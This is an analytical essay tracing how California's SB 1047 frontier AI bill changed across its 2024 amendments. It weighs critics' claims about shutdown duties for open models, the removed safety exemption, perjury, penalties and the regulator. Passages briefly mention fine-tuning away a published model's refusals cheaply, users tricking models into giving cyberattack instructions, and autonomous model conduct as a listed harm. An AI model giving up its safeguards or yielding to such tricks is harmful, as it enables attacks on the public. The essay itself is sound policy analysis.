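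The word "possession" comes from the 5 June definition, which had been removed from the bill by then. Wiener may have been thinking of that version, or of what the 20 June rewrite was supposed to do. The definition had just lost half of its control condition, so calling it "crystal clear" was too strong.

Andreessen Horowitz replied on 2 August that Wiener's statement was inaccurate, because the requirement applied to all covered models, "whether in the control of the developer or not", and a developer's control mattered only for derivatives. According to LegiScan's dates, the current version was that of 3 July, and the firm cited the right subsection. It described the three items in the definition of a full shutdown accurately, but its conclusion about open models was probably wrong, because unmodified copies counted as derivatives, which the firm did not mention. Earlier in the letter,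 it had quoted the item on modified copies, which comes directly after the one on unmodified copies in the definition of a derivative.

The firm had found a real defect but overstated its importance. Its objection still applied to the July text as a criticism of the drafting, and the legislature fixed the defect that month by adding four words.

The letter made two other, weaker arguments about the shutdown duty. One was that developers would have to put a kill switch in every model, because the duty began before training and a developer could not know in advance whether a model would be covered. This had some force in the spring, under the performance test, because nobody can be sure how good a model will be before training it. The 5 June amendments made this part of the objection out of date, because a developer about to spend $100 million on a training run knows roughly how much compute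 it will use and what it will cost, and one planning to spend a tenth of that knows it is nowhere near the threshold.

The firm also compared kill switches to backdoors in encryption, which hackers can exploit as easily as the authorities can. The comparison fits a hidden switch in the model's software, but not a company's ability to turn off its own servers, which every company with servers already has and must protect. The committee had said in June that the capability could be in the hardware, and the *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, an unsigned summary of the August text, notes that the bill did not prescribe a particular shutdown method.

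Wiener had said that the bill protected open source, pointing to provisions that included a new advisory committee and a seat for the open-source community on the board. Andreessen Horowitz replied that the bill contained no such protections. The advisory committee could only issue guidelines and give advice, and the firm feared that courts would treat even voluntary guidelines as evidence of what was reasonable. That is a fair criticism of the committee, which let open developers give their views but didn't relieve them of any duty. But limiting the shutdown requirement to derivatives "controlled by a developer" was a protection, and it mattered most to developers who publish their weights, because they can't control the copies others make.

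### Fei-Fei Li on 6 August

The best-known version of the objection came from Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford. In *'The Godmother of AI' says California's well-intended AI bill will harm...*, published in Fortune on 6 August, Li (2024) argued that SB 1047 "will shackle open-source development". She wrote that all models over a certain threshold had to include a kill switch, by which "the program can be shut down at any time". If developers feared that "the programs they download and build on will be deleted", she argued, they would write less code and collaborate less, which would "devastate the open-source community". She expected universities to suffer too, because students learn on models with open weights.

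The 3 July print was still current. Li did not cite a version or section, and her description of the duty does not show whether she had read that print or was repeating an objection from the spring. If "a covered model" means any covered model, wherever it is, the July text did require a shutdown capability for all of them.

Her fear of deletion is harder to support. A full shutdown meant that a model stopped operating. The bill at that time allowed deletion only by court order, and the privacy committee had said in June that this remedy was available only after harm or in response to an imminent threat to public safety. Such an order could force a company to erase its own weights, but it would not remove copies from other people's computers. Andreessen Horowitz had argued more carefully four days earlier that start-ups that depended on a covered model could suddenly lose access if the developer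 had to shut it down. That is a risk for a start-up that pays to use a model on the developer's servers, but one that has downloaded the weights is much safer from it.

The kill switch also did not threaten the models that students were using in August 2024. Wiener had pointed out in July that no publicly released model had used 10^26 FLOP, so every open model then available was outside the definition. Li could still reasonably fear that companies would stop publishing their largest models in future, and an unclear shutdown duty might have encouraged them to stop. A company's lawyers could advise against a release if they thought a court might adopt the strict reading, even if they did not believe that reading was right.

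The next day, the California Chamber of Commerce's *'Godmother of AI' Warns SB 1047 AI Bill Restricts Innovation* repeated Li's warning about restrictions on open-source development. It added no argument of its own, so its objection is right only if hers is. The cognitive scientist and AI critic Gary Marcus disagreed with Li in *Dear Fei-Fei*, replying that, as he understood the latest version, the kill switch requirement did not apply to open models once they were out of the original developer's control. The committee had given the same answer in June, and Wiener had given it in July. This is the better reading of the bill, but only Marcus presented it as an interpretation.

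In September, Brookings examined Li's claim as a possible misrepresentation and found the case "more ambiguous" than others on its list. Almost seven weeks before Li wrote, the legislature had limited the shutdown duty for derivatives, including unmodified copies, to those a developer controlled. But the same amendment applied the duty to "a covered model" without qualification, and Brookings accepted that this could have confused people. The verdict seems right for Li's statement that covered models needed a kill switch, but it is too lenient on her prediction that people would lose programs they had downloaded, which no part of the July text supported.

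The legislature responded within the month by adding the control condition to the second item. Few people would have learned this from the sponsors. Calvin's overview of the August amendments covers fine-tuning and the public computing cluster in its section on open source, but it does not mention the new definition of a full shutdown. The closest it comes is noting that the bill no longer named shutdown or deletion among the court's remedies. That concession was smaller than it sounds, because a court could still grant an injunction and any other relief it thought appropriate.

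The law professor Mark Lemley still raised this objection after the amendment, while the bill was waiting for Newsom's decision. In an interview, Stanford Law School's *Is a "Rogue AI" Catastrophe Coming?*, he said it was essentially impossible for companies that release their code to track changes to it and "ensure that an 'off switch' is effective". He added that the bill's authors had reduced the harm to open source but that compliance would still be a significant burden. By then the bill did not require anyone to ensure that an off switch worked on a copy they did not control, so that part of his objection was out of date. The compliance burden was real, but it came from other clauses.

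### What open developers still had to do

Under the final text, a developer who published the weights of a covered model still had to be able to shut down the copies it ran itself. Cluster operators also still had to be able to cut off whatever a customer was using to train or run models, if that customer used enough computing power to train a covered model. The data centre, though not the developer, might therefore have been able to shut down a downloaded copy running on that scale.

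The more important duties concerned the decision to release a model. The California Legislature's enrolled text required a developer to take reasonable care to implement safeguards that would prevent the model and its derivatives from causing a critical harm. These duties did not depend on the developer controlling the model. The developer's tests had to assess the possible effects of modifications, which the bill defined to include "removing safeguards". The ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk also applied to open releases.

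Suppose a company publishes a covered model that refuses to help with cyberattacks. A stranger trains the refusals away and uses the model to attack a power grid, causing $600 million of damage. The company has no duty to shut down the stranger's copy. But the Attorney General could sue, and a jury might decide that a careful company would have expected somebody to remove the refusals. Brookings thought a jury could find this, noting that determined people could strip the safeguards from the leading open models of the time in 45 minutes for less than $2.50.

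The company would have had several defences. The bill excluded harms that the company's release did not cause or materially enable, and harms from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. The *Section-By-Section Summary* expected judges to ask whether the attacker could have done the same damage without the developer's help. Brookings pointed out that negligence law already applied to AI developers, so the bill made open release riskier only to the extent that it went beyond that law.

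Publishing the weights would probably still have counted against the company if a court had to judge whether it had taken reasonable care. The court could have compared its safety plan with those of developers of similarly powerful models, and developers that keep their weights private can plan to watch for misuse, block an account or withdraw the model when something goes wrong. The company could do none of this for the copies it had given away, so it would have had to show that releasing the model was reasonable at the time.

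## The exemption for models judged safe before training, removed in June

Until 20 June 2024, a developer could exempt a covered model from most of SB 1047's duties, including the shutdown duty, by showing that the model could not help cause a catastrophe. The bill first called this a "positive safety determination" and, from 16 April, a "limited duty exemption". The California Chamber of Commerce objected that the exemption made training a frontier model impossible. The Assembly then removed the exemption, so the full set of duties applied to every covered model, even a harmless one.

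### What a developer had to show

Under the February version of SB 1047, a developer could claim the exemption only if it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model had a hazardous capability or might come close to having one. Only original models could qualify, because derivatives were already free of most duties.

The developer had to leave a "reasonable margin for safety", which the bill never quantified. It also had to allow for what other people might do to the model after training, such as training it further, connecting it to tools or removing its safeguards. A dangerous ability counted even if it appeared only after outside experts had modified the model. A developer therefore couldn't qualify for the exemption just by training a model to refuse dangerous requests, because the model had to be unable to help even if someone removed the refusals.

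A developer could qualify for the exemption before or after training. Before training there is no model to test, so the bill relied on a comparison. A developer could claim the exemption if its model would score lower on all the relevant benchmarks than an existing model that was already exempt, or than one that was too small to be covered and "manifestly lacks hazardous capabilities". By April the new model also had to have no greater general capability than the older one. A developer that didn't qualify before training could try again by testing the finished model.

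To claim the exemption before training, a developer had to certify its reasons to the Frontier Model Division under penalty of perjury. By March, the bill excused a developer that claimed the exemption by honest mistake if it reported the mistake within 30 days of finishing training and stopped running the model until it complied. The exemption gave no protection if the developer had overlooked a foreseeable risk, meaning one that the developer of a comparable model or certain public bodies had identified by the time of release.

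The developer of an exempt model did not need a shutdown capability, safety plan, release safeguards or yearly certification. The privacy committee wrote that such models were exempt from all of the bill's later requirements, which was nearly right. Under the 16 April version of the bill, the developer still had to report some safety incidents and, if it sold access to the model, publish a price list.

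That print changed the provision's name but not the test for qualifying. In *Q and A on Proposed SB 1047*, Mowshowitz thought the renamed exemption mostly worked as before and was easier to understand. The test changed on 5 June to require a developer to "provide reasonable assurance" that the model did not have a hazardous capability and would not come close to one. Mowshowitz regarded this as a clarification. It probably helped developers a little, because a strict reading of the old wording could have required them to rule out even remote possibilities.

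### The catch-22

The Chamber led a coalition of trade associations against the bill, and the Senate Judiciary Committee quoted the coalition's objection in its analysis for the 2 April hearing. The coalition argued that developers have to train a model before they can test it, but the bill barred them from training a model until they had determined that it was safe. According to the coalition, this left developers in "a perpetual catch-22" and stopped them from training frontier models altogether.

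The first half of the argument is right. Nobody can test a model that does not exist, and a developer trying to build the most capable model in the world had no stronger model to compare it with. The second half was wrong under every version of the bill. As the Senate committee replied, a developer had to determine *whether* it could make a positive safety determination, and it was allowed to conclude that it could not. The committee expected most developers to reach that conclusion.

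Under the March text, a company that wanted to train a record-breaking model would conclude that it could not yet rule out hazardous capabilities. Before training, it would secure the model against theft, build in a shutdown capability, and write a safety plan that named the tests it would run. If those tests ruled out hazardous capabilities with the required margin after training, the company could claim the exemption and most of its duties would end. Otherwise, it could still release the model with safeguards, unless an unreasonable risk of catastrophe remained.

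The objection became weaker still on 16 April, when developers no longer had to consider the question before training. But the Chamber repeated it in June with the same conclusion and in largely the same words, after updating the name of the provision and the test for qualifying. The privacy committee quoted this new version without dating the letter, but it was written between 5 June, when the "reasonable assurance" test it mentions first appeared, and the committee's hearing on 18 June.

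In June, the Assembly privacy committee accepted the argument that a Senate committee had rejected in April, even though the text now gave it less support. The privacy committee said the quotation explained why the exemption put developers "in an impossible position". But the old clauses it reprinted in the same document include the word "may" and the route for developers who didn't claim the exemption.

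The Chamber could have made a better argument from another clause, which required developers without an exemption to "refrain from initiating training" if there remained an unreasonable risk that someone, or the model itself, could use its hazardous capabilities to cause a critical harm. This clause did require developers to judge a model that did not exist yet, and it could have stopped a training run. A developer could have complied by keeping the model secure during training, so the clause was far from a ban on frontier models. But it was the closest the bill came to what the Chamber described, and the June amendments deleted it along with the exemption.

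### Why the committee removed the exemption

Besides the timing problem, the privacy committee objected to the exemption on principle. The bill treated models above a certain amount of compute as inherently risky, so it made "little sense to fully exempt a subset" of them. All developers of covered models would now have to set up a governance programme and carry out basic risk assessments.

This is hard to reconcile with another passage in the analysis, where the committee accepts that models trained with 10^26 FLOP "may end up being completely harmless" and that testing them rigorously might make no sense in five years. The committee's answer was to let the Frontier Model Division change the compute threshold starting in 2027. But that would free whole classes of models, and only after the Division had issued a regulation, whereas the exemption could free a single harmless model as soon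 as its developer had the evidence.

A better argument for removing the exemption is that a developer that wrongly thought its model was harmless would have had no safety plan and perhaps no means of shutting the model down. The committee only hinted at this when it called the exemption a way for developers to "self-certify". The bill allowed penalties for an unreasonable claim, but only after someone had discovered the developer's error.

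### What supporters thought had been lost

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who supported the bill, had expected the exemption to matter a great deal. He thought the first models above 10^26 FLOP would probably not have hazardous capabilities, so exempt models would be common. He expected that perhaps three companies at the frontier would have to test their models and make their own case for an exemption, while everyone else could point to a stronger exempt model and start training without a safety plan.

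Greenblatt also saw weaknesses in the comparison, which required lower scores on *all* relevant benchmarks without listing them. Benchmark scores are noisy. Suppose there are 20 benchmarks and a weaker model has a 5 percent chance of beating the stronger one on each by luck. If these chances are independent, the weaker model will score lower on all 20 only 36 percent of the time (0.95^20). Greenblatt suggested relaxing the rule. He also asked what would happen to a developer that had relied on another company's exemption if a court later overturned that exemption.

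Greenblatt thought that removing the exemption probably made compliance notably more expensive without improving safety. A developer could still argue that its model was safe because it wasn't capable enough to do serious harm, but it would have to meet all the other duties as well. Developers behind the frontier lost the most because they could no longer claim an exemption before training. Greenblatt became less sure that the bill was good, though he still thought it would probably do more good than harm.

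Mowshowitz defended the exemption in *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, published on 6 June, two weeks before the Assembly removed the clause. He thought it did "an excellent job" of preventing false positives, meaning harmless models that the bill would otherwise burden. A developer behind the frontier only had to point that out. He complained that people had misrepresented the clause "over and over". The post does not show what he thought of the removal.

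Under the 19 June version of the bill, a company spending $150 million on a model plainly weaker than one already exempt could file a certificate and train with few other duties. The 20 June version required security measures, a shutdown capability, a written plan with a yearly review, a risk assessment, safeguards before release, a yearly certification and, from 2028, outside audits. Greenblatt is probably right that these would add little safety if the model really is harmless. They might still catch a developer that has misjudged its model, so "no improvement" seems a little too strong. The burden would also vary with the risk, at least for security, because the bill required protections appropriate to the model.

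The Chamber's objection therefore backfired. It had treated an optional exemption from the duties as a condition for training, and the committee responded by removing the exemption, which left more models subject to the main duties. A critic updating the objection would have had to complain instead that the bill had no exemption for models shown to be safe. The amendments did lighten some other duties. The bill had required developers to implement "all covered guidance", including industry best practices, which the coalition had called unworkable in April because nobody knew what would count. From 20 June, developers only had to consider guidance from the Division and reputable standards bodies.

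### From "hazardous capability" to "critical harm"

The same amendments made "critical harm" the bill's main term for danger, replacing "hazardous capability", which covered only harms that would be much harder to cause without a covered model. The privacy committee found it confusing to switch between the two terms and rewrote the duties around the risk that a model would cause or enable a critical harm.

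This moved the focus from what a model could do to what was likely to happen. The exemption had depended on capability alone, so adding safeguards could not qualify a model for it. Under the new wording, a capable model could satisfy the bill if its safeguards kept the risk reasonable. The California Legislature's enrolled text expressly let the testing procedure take safeguards into account "as appropriate".

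The list of harms also changed. Mass casualties from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, or from a model acting on its own, now counted even if the damage came to less than $500 million. But the conduct of a model acting on its own now had to amount to a serious or violent felony. In the 5 June version, any crime that injured someone or harmed property had been enough.

The committee also dropped the comparison with a world without covered models. It said the old definition might have missed a stabbing spree by an autonomous robot, because the robot's maker could just as easily have stabbed people directly. Wiener and the sponsors said the comparison was only meant to exclude harms from models giving out information that people could easily find elsewhere. The new text therefore excluded harms from information that was "otherwise publicly accessible". The committee called this imperfect,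 partly because the information online might have come from another advanced AI.

Under the spring text, a model could count as hazardous for giving help that was already available from other covered models, including exempt ones. Mowshowitz had wanted a different comparison. On 5 June the legislature changed the baseline to a world that included exempt models, and he welcomed this as a fix for one of his main concerns. The fix depended on the exemption, so it ended when the exemption was removed 15 days later. The enrolled text moved back towards the older baseline, at least for information. It excused a harm only if an ordinary person could reasonably get the information "from sources other than a covered model or covered model derivative".

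### Dating a criticism by its words

These changes make it possible to estimate which text a critic was reading, even when the criticism has no date.

| Words used for a current provision | Prints they fit |
|---|---|
| "Positive safety determination" | 7 February to 8 April |
| "Limited duty exemption", with a duty to "reasonably exclude the possibility" of danger | 16 April to 16 May |
| "Limited duty exemption", with "reasonable assurance" as its test | 5 June only |
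| "Hazardous capability" as the main defined danger | 7 February to 5 June |
| "Critical harm" with its own list of harms | 20 June onwards |

"Critical harm" appeared in every version, so the phrase does not show by itself that a critic had read the June amendments. "Reasonable assurance" was already in the February rules for safety plans and stayed in the bill until August, so it helps date a criticism only when the critic applies it to the exemption. The method also can't distinguish between versions that share the same wording. For example, the coalition's objection in the April analysis might describe either the February or the March text, though this doesn't affect whether the objection was right.

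In its critique of the 3 July print, Context Fund used the bill's current term when it objected to "an ambiguous definition of critical harm". The objection had some basis, because the bill's list of such harms ended with other grave harms "of comparable severity" and put no number on "mass casualties". Both features remained in the enrolled text, so this part of the critique applied until the veto.

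An objection that uses an old term may still apply to the current bill. Suppose a columnist writes in July that the "hazardous capability" rules make developers answer for a stranger's $500 million cyberattack. The term is a month out of date, but the objection still applies because developers still had to guard against other people using their models for such an attack. Changing the term to "critical harm" would not fix a complaint that developers must prove a model harmless before training it. The bill had never required that proof, and since 20 June it had no longer offered an exemption for models judged safe before training.

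## The August changes to the standard of care, perjury, penalties and the regulator

The belief that developers had to prove their models safe persisted after the exemption was removed. After June, SB 1047 still required every developer of a covered model to provide "reasonable assurance" of safety. A company officer had to certify compliance under penalty of perjury, and a new state office would read the certificates. The 19 August version changed all these provisions and the conditions for fining a developer.

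### Reasonable assurance becomes reasonable care

In the text that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed for 20 June, a safety plan had to provide reasonable assurance that the developer would not produce a model or derivative that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling a critical harm. The plan also had to identify tests sufficient to provide that assurance.

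Opponents often described this as a duty to prove or guarantee that no possible use of a model would end in catastrophe. Brookings quotes a letter against the bill in which researchers at the California Institute of Technology called that degree of confidence "virtually impossible". Brookings agrees that nobody could reach it, because it is hard to find out everything a large language model can do. But when the researchers released their letter, the bill already included a clause that reasonable assurance "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty". That clause was in the text from 5 June to 19 August, so the letter must date from that period.

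The clause defeats the complaint as Brookings reports it. The complaint also did not account for the fact that developers only had to be reasonably sure that their model posed no *unreasonable* risk of a critical harm. A company could give that assurance while knowing that a skilled attacker could get some help from its model, provided that its safeguards had reduced the risk of a catastrophe to a reasonable level.

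A narrower complaint would have been sound, because "less than practical certainty" could mean many different levels of certainty. The broad complaint would also have been easier to defend before 5 June, when the bill did not explain the phrase.

The same mistake appears in the International Center for Law & Economics' *CA SB 1047 AI bill coalition letter* (2024), from June. The coalition wrote that the limited duty exemption would require developers to "guarantee that their models cannot be misused", even before training. No version of the bill that month required a guarantee, and the exemption was optional.

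The August wording shifted the standard from a developer's confidence to its conduct. Under the California Legislature's enrolled text, the safety plan has to specify protections that would satisfy the developer's duty to take reasonable care to avoid producing an unreasonably risky model. A company that runs every test experts recommend could still be unsure whether its model could help someone design a pathogen. It may be unable to provide reasonable assurance, but it has probably taken reasonable care in its testing. It still might not be allowed to release the model, because the bill kept its ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk, and that ban did not mention care.

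The new text also listed four things for a court to consider: the quality of the safety plan, how faithfully the developer followed it, how the plan compared with those of developers of similarly powerful models, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks. All four were "relevant but not conclusive". Most of this came from the June text, which required the Frontier Model Division to use a very similar list to draft model jury instructions that the state's Judicial Council could adopt or ignore. In August the legislature put the list into the bill itself.

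According to Brookings, the change probably made the bill less rigorous on safety but more legally certain, since courts have applied reasonable care for hundreds of years. That seems right, and it means the critics won a real concession with a largely mistaken objection.

Some writers then adopted the new phrase, "reasonable care", but still described the old standard of assurance. NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024), sent by a coalition in August, complained that developers would have to provide "reasonable care" that their models won't create harm. A company can provide assurance that something won't happen, but care is not a promise about results. Consumer Watchdog's *CA AI Bills Get Watered Down As They Move to Senate Floor*, which regretted the amendments, used the same construction. The veto letter's main objection was that the bill regulated the development of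 models instead of their misuse. That was true of every version, and the coalition was right that the amendments had not changed it.

### The perjury clause

Until August, the bill required a developer's chief technology officer or a more senior officer to certify each year, under penalty of perjury, that the developer was complying. The certificate had to describe the critical harms the model might reasonably cause, assess the risk that the safety plan would fail to prevent them, and explain how the officer had checked compliance.

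Critics were right that this created a criminal risk. According to the legislature's official summary of the July print, the bill expanded "the scope of the crime of perjury". The dispute was over what someone would have to do to commit it. Brookings says a California prosecutor has to show that a person willfully stated as true something they knew was false, so an honest mistake or a prediction that turns out wrong is not perjury. Brookings adds that prosecutors rarely bring the charge and even more rarely win a conviction, because intent is hard to prove.

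Andreessen Horowitz made the best case against the perjury clause on 2 August, 17 days before it was removed. The firm accepted that perjury requires willful conduct, but argued that the statements were too imprecise for anyone to swear to safely. An officer would have to decide which risks to include and how to describe them, and might be prosecuted for leaving out a dire outcome, however unlikely. Lawyers would therefore tell companies to list every risk they could think of, which would make the certificates less informative. The firm cited research on financial reporting which found that, above a certain level, more disclosure is associated with worse decisions by analysts.

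The prediction about lawyers is convincing. The fear of prosecution is less convincing, because an officer who considers a remote risk and leaves it out has not stated anything they know to be false. An officer who hides a bad test result could face prosecution, but the clause was meant to cover that conduct.

The firm also wrote that software developers had never had to certify risks under penalty of perjury "even before those products are made commercially available". This objection fits the limited duty exemption, which a developer could claim by certificate before training, but the Assembly had removed that exemption six weeks earlier. The 20 June text made the first certificate due within 30 days after a model's release, as does the enrolled text.

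The August amendments replaced the certificate with a "statement of compliance", sent to the Attorney General. The same officers sign it, and it covers the same harms and the same doubts about the safety plan. Calvin, writing for the sponsors, explained that the bill now imposed "no new criminal liability" and that the statements came under existing law on false documents submitted to a public agency. Brookings describes this as the state's standard civil liability for lying in such documents. The bill left all other laws in force, so officers still could not lie freely. Only the part of Andreessen Horowitz's objection about lawyers and long lists still applied, because a company still had reason to protect itself in a document written for the Attorney General.

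Most of the dated warnings about criminal liability came before the change. In June, the coalition letter published by the International Center for Law & Economics warned of criminal liability for actions beyond a developer's control. The start-up accelerator Y Combinator promoted the idea that developers could go to jail for failing to anticipate misuse, an idea Wiener rejected in his letter of 1 July. Brookings quotes, without a date, a warning that the Frontier Model Division would have "police powers" to jail developers for "thoughtcrime". That was wrong for every version of the bill, because the Division could advise the Attorney General about violations but not arrest or prosecute anyone.

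*The Endgame of California's Anti-AI Bill*, published in From the New World after the amendments, repeats the prison claim about the old bill. It accepts that the text had "genuinely improved" on criminal liability, but describes the earlier version as "arresting researchers for publishing open source models". The offence in the earlier version was lying in a certificate, and no version made it a crime to publish a model.

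### Which remedies needed harm first

In a letter of 23 July, Anthropic (2024) objected that the state could sue AI companies for large penalties "even if no actual harm has occurred". The company was commenting on the 3 July print, but the basis for its objection is easy to see in the California Legislature's print of 5 June. That print let a court grant an injunction, or order a developer to delete a model, only in response to death, injury, damage to property, theft, or an imminent risk or threat to public safety. This condition applied only to relief under the same paragraph, and the paragraphs that followed, on damages, shutdown orders and civil penalties, had none.

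| Remedy against a developer | 5 June text | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Injunction | Only after harm, or with an imminent risk | No such condition in the bill |
| Deletion of the model | Same condition; not for violations before 2026 | Not named |
| Order for a full shutdown | No condition from 2026; before that, only for an imminent threat | Not named |
| Damages | No stated condition, for violations from July 2025 | No stated condition |
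| Civil penalty of up to 10 percent of training compute cost, then 30 percent | No condition, for violations from 2026 | Only for harm or an imminent risk, from 2026 |

The missing condition matters little for damages, which require somebody to have suffered a loss, but it mattered a great deal for penalties. Suppose a developer spends $200 million on the compute for a model and never writes a safety plan, but nothing bad happens. Under the June text, it could have faced a penalty of up to $20 million, and up to $60 million for a later violation, but not an injunction unless there was an imminent risk. Under the final text, the Attorney General could not collect a penalty without harm or imminent risk, but could ask a court to order the company to write the plan.

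The amendments reversed the June arrangement. Calvin's overview describes the change to injunctions as a "simplification" that brought the bill closer to existing law, under which a court grants an injunction only if a wrongful act threatens irreparable injury. He calls the bar "high but reachable when truly necessary". The final text does not state the condition that the June text did, though judges might well have applied the bar Calvin describes.

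In a letter to Newsom on 21 August, Anthropic (2024) accurately wrote that the Attorney General could still enforce the entire bill through injunctions, even before harm occurred, and that this power was much narrower than before but still "a vector for overreach". A court could have ordered a developer to hire an auditor, publish its safety plan or hold back a model that posed an unreasonable risk. Under its general powers, the court could also still have ordered a model to be shut down or deleted.

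The concession on penalties also covered only developers' safety duties. Punishing a whistleblower could still bring a penalty under the Labor Code, even if no wider harm had occurred. Operators of computing clusters could be fined $50,000 for a first failure to check a customer and $100,000 for later ones. Penalties for related violations were capped at $10 million for operators and auditors alike.

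Summaries by people who liked the bill were less accurate than Anthropic's. Brookings wrote that the Attorney General could now sue only once "critical harm is imminent or has already occurred". This leaves out injunctions and overstates the harm required for penalties, since any bodily injury or property damage caused by a violation was enough. Consumer Watchdog, citing TechCrunch, wrote that the state could now sue for injunctive relief only after an event. That is nearly the opposite of the final text, in which an injunction was the main remedy available before an event. The privacy committee had made a similar mistake in June, when its summary applied the harm condition to damages and shutdown orders as well. The committee omitted the section on remedies from the text it printed, so it may have been describing changes it planned to make.

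From the New World objected that the amended bill would still fine researchers enough to bankrupt "any individual or small company". This is hard to believe, because the penalty depended on the size of the training run. For a model that cost just over $100 million to train, the maximum penalty for a first violation was about $10 million, a tenth of what the developer had already spent on compute. For someone who fine-tuned a covered model for just over $10 million, it would have been about $1 million if only the fine-tuning counted. A large damages award could more realistically ruin a company, and the bill did not cap damages.

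### Was the Frontier Model Division eliminated?

Calvin's overview announced the "Elimination of the Frontier Model Division". From the New World called this headline "clearly misleading", because the legislature had only renamed the Division the "Board of Frontier Models". Dean Ball, who writes the newsletter Hyperdimensional and had opposed the bill since February, thought the Division "still exists in all but name". He wrote in *SB 1047 is Amended* that most of its important functions now belonged to the Board.

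The claim about renaming is wrong, because the Board had been in the bill since 20 June, when the Assembly put it directly above the Division. In August it grew from five members to nine. Under the enrolled text, the Government Operations Agency writes the regulations and guidance, and the Board has to approve them before they take effect, so the Board did not inherit the Division's work either. Brookings made the same mistake as Ball when it wrote that the Board would update the thresholds and issue guidance.

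The critics could have made a better argument. Calvin explains that the Division's "three most important responsibilities" (resetting the compute thresholds, issuing safety guidance and regulating audits) would pass to the "already existing" Government Operations Agency. But the Division had been part of that agency since June, and the Board that oversaw the Division would still oversee the agency's use of these three powers. Developers worried about who would decide which models were covered therefore had little reason to feel relieved.

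One of the regulator's powers, over audits, became stronger. The Division was to run an optional scheme for accrediting auditors, whereas the agency had to issue binding audit rules every year. The safety guidance remained advisory, but Ball expected it to turn into rules in practice whatever its legal status. Anthropic saw how this could happen, because auditors would have to measure compliance with all the safety duties, including reasonable care, under conditions set by the agency that also published the guidance. The company's best understanding was that this would not lead to unnecessary enforcement before harm, but it found the language ambiguous enough to raise concerns.

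The enrolled text omits most of the Division's tasks. These included reviewing every developer's certificate and publishing summaries, advising the Attorney General on possible violations, publishing anonymous reports of safety incidents, and drafting guidance on when an AI incident amounts to a state of emergency. It also omits the developer fees that would have paid for this work and that the June coalition letter had objected to. Developers also lost the advisory committee on open-source AI, which was eliminated along with the Division, though the open-source community kept its seat on the Board.

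"Elimination" was therefore accurate about the office but described poorly what happened to its powers. Calvin corrected that impression in the three sentences after the heading, so the charge of deception seems unfair. After 19 August, people could no longer object to the fees or to a new office that would read companies' filings and refer them for prosecution, but they could still object to state officials resetting the thresholds and writing safety guidance.

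### What Anthropic asked for and what it got

Much of the August version came from a July letter that Hank Dempsey, Anthropic's state and local policy lead, sent to Buffy Wicks, the chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee. Anthropic did not support the bill as it stood. It promised support if the legislature made all the changes Anthropic proposed, and wrote that it "may or may not" support a bill with only some of them.

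Anthropic wanted the state to deter catastrophes instead of prescribing how to prevent them. Developers would have to publish a safety plan but could decide what to put in it. If a plan that fell short of best practice materially contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share liability even if somebody else had misused the model. Anthropic argued that a state agency with no experience of building such models could easily get the rules wrong. Its own leaders had spent months drafting the company's safety policy, and applying it to a first product launch still uncovered many ambiguities.

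| Request in July | Final text | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Make the quality of the safety plan a factor in judging reasonable care | One of four factors | Met |
| Remove perjury and criminal penalties | Removed | Met |
| Publish a redacted safety plan instead of filing it with the Division | Adopted, with full access for the Attorney General | Met |
| Drop the duty to publish uniform prices | Dropped | Met |
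| Abolish the Division and let the agency raise the compute threshold | Division abolished; agency can also lower thresholds, issue guidance and regulate audits | Partly met |
| Before harm, enforce only the duty to have and follow a plan, honesty about it, and imminent catastrophic risks | Penalties narrowed; injunctions cover the whole bill | Partly met |
| Stop requiring exact, reproducible tests before training | Details due before release, but still enough for others to replicate the tests | Partly met |
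| Count a fine-tune as a new model at $10 million or 10 percent of the original cost, whichever is greater | $10 million floor, with a compute limit | Partly met |
| Drop customer checks by cluster operators | Kept | Not met |
| Allow 15 days to report a safety incident | 72 hours | Not met |
| Remove the open-ended category of "other grave harms" | Kept | Not met |
| Limit whistleblower rules to direct employees and the safety plan | Contractors and wider risks still included | Mostly not met |

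The Los Angeles Times (2024) reported on 16 August that Wiener said the amendments took Anthropic's concerns into account. Five days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Newsom that the bill was "halfway between our suggested version and the original bill", which looks about right. He said its benefits now "likely outweigh its costs", but added, "we are not certain of this". The letter did not ask Newsom to sign the bill, so calling it an endorsement slightly overstates Amodei's support.

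Amodei most valued that companies would have to be honest with the public about their safety plans and that their liability would depend partly on how good those plans were. He thought the burden was feasible for a company like Anthropic. His remaining complaints were about audits, injunctions, customer checks, the short deadline for reporting incidents and whistleblower rules that people could abuse. He thought the bill had attracted so much opposition partly because its supporters had underestimated the harm done by unnecessary rules "until very late in the process". The legislature printed one more amended version the next day, which changed the Board's membership rules but did not affect any of these points.

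Anthropic later described SB 1047 in terms that fit the July version better than the final one. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, Wiener's next bill on frontier AI, in 2025, it contrasted that bill's disclosure rules with the "prescriptive technical mandates" that had "plagued" the earlier effort. The final SB 1047 still contained mandates, such as the shutdown requirement. But Amodei had told Newsom in August 2024 that companies would decide the details of their safety plans, and had listed this among the bill's benefits.

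### Dean Ball's objections after the amendments

Ball had thought Anthropic's proposals sensible and had hoped for a compromise, but after reading the amended bill he concluded that his main criticisms had changed little since February. He still thought that the regulator would be inexpert and open to political pressure, and that the bill required companies to meet safety standards that did not exist yet. He also thought its liability rules would make it difficult, perhaps impossible, to release the most advanced future models openly.

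Ball's criticism of the regulator was partly out of date. His point about standards still applied, and Anthropic agreed that AI safety was a young field without established best practices. But Anthropic thought a flexible duty would push companies to develop the missing standards, while Ball thought courts and officials would end up inventing them, with results that companies could not predict.

Ball weakened this argument with a poor example. He wrote that a critical harm includes "providing precise instructions" for a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, which users could already trick nearly all AI models into doing. In the enrolled text, instructions are not a critical harm unless an attack follows and does damage on the bill's catastrophic scale.

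Ball was more accurate about liability. He read Anthropic's proposal as making a developer's liability depend largely on its safety plan, whereas the final text made the plan one of several factors for a court to weigh. He was right that a good plan did not guarantee protection under the final text. But the text does not support his fear that this would amount to strict liability, meaning liability regardless of how careful the developer had been, because a developer that took reasonable care would have a defence. He acknowledged that others disputed his reading of Anthropic's letter, and the letter supports both readings. It describes a framework in which a defective plan triggers liability, but its list of amendments would make the plan only "a factor", which is what the legislature adopted.

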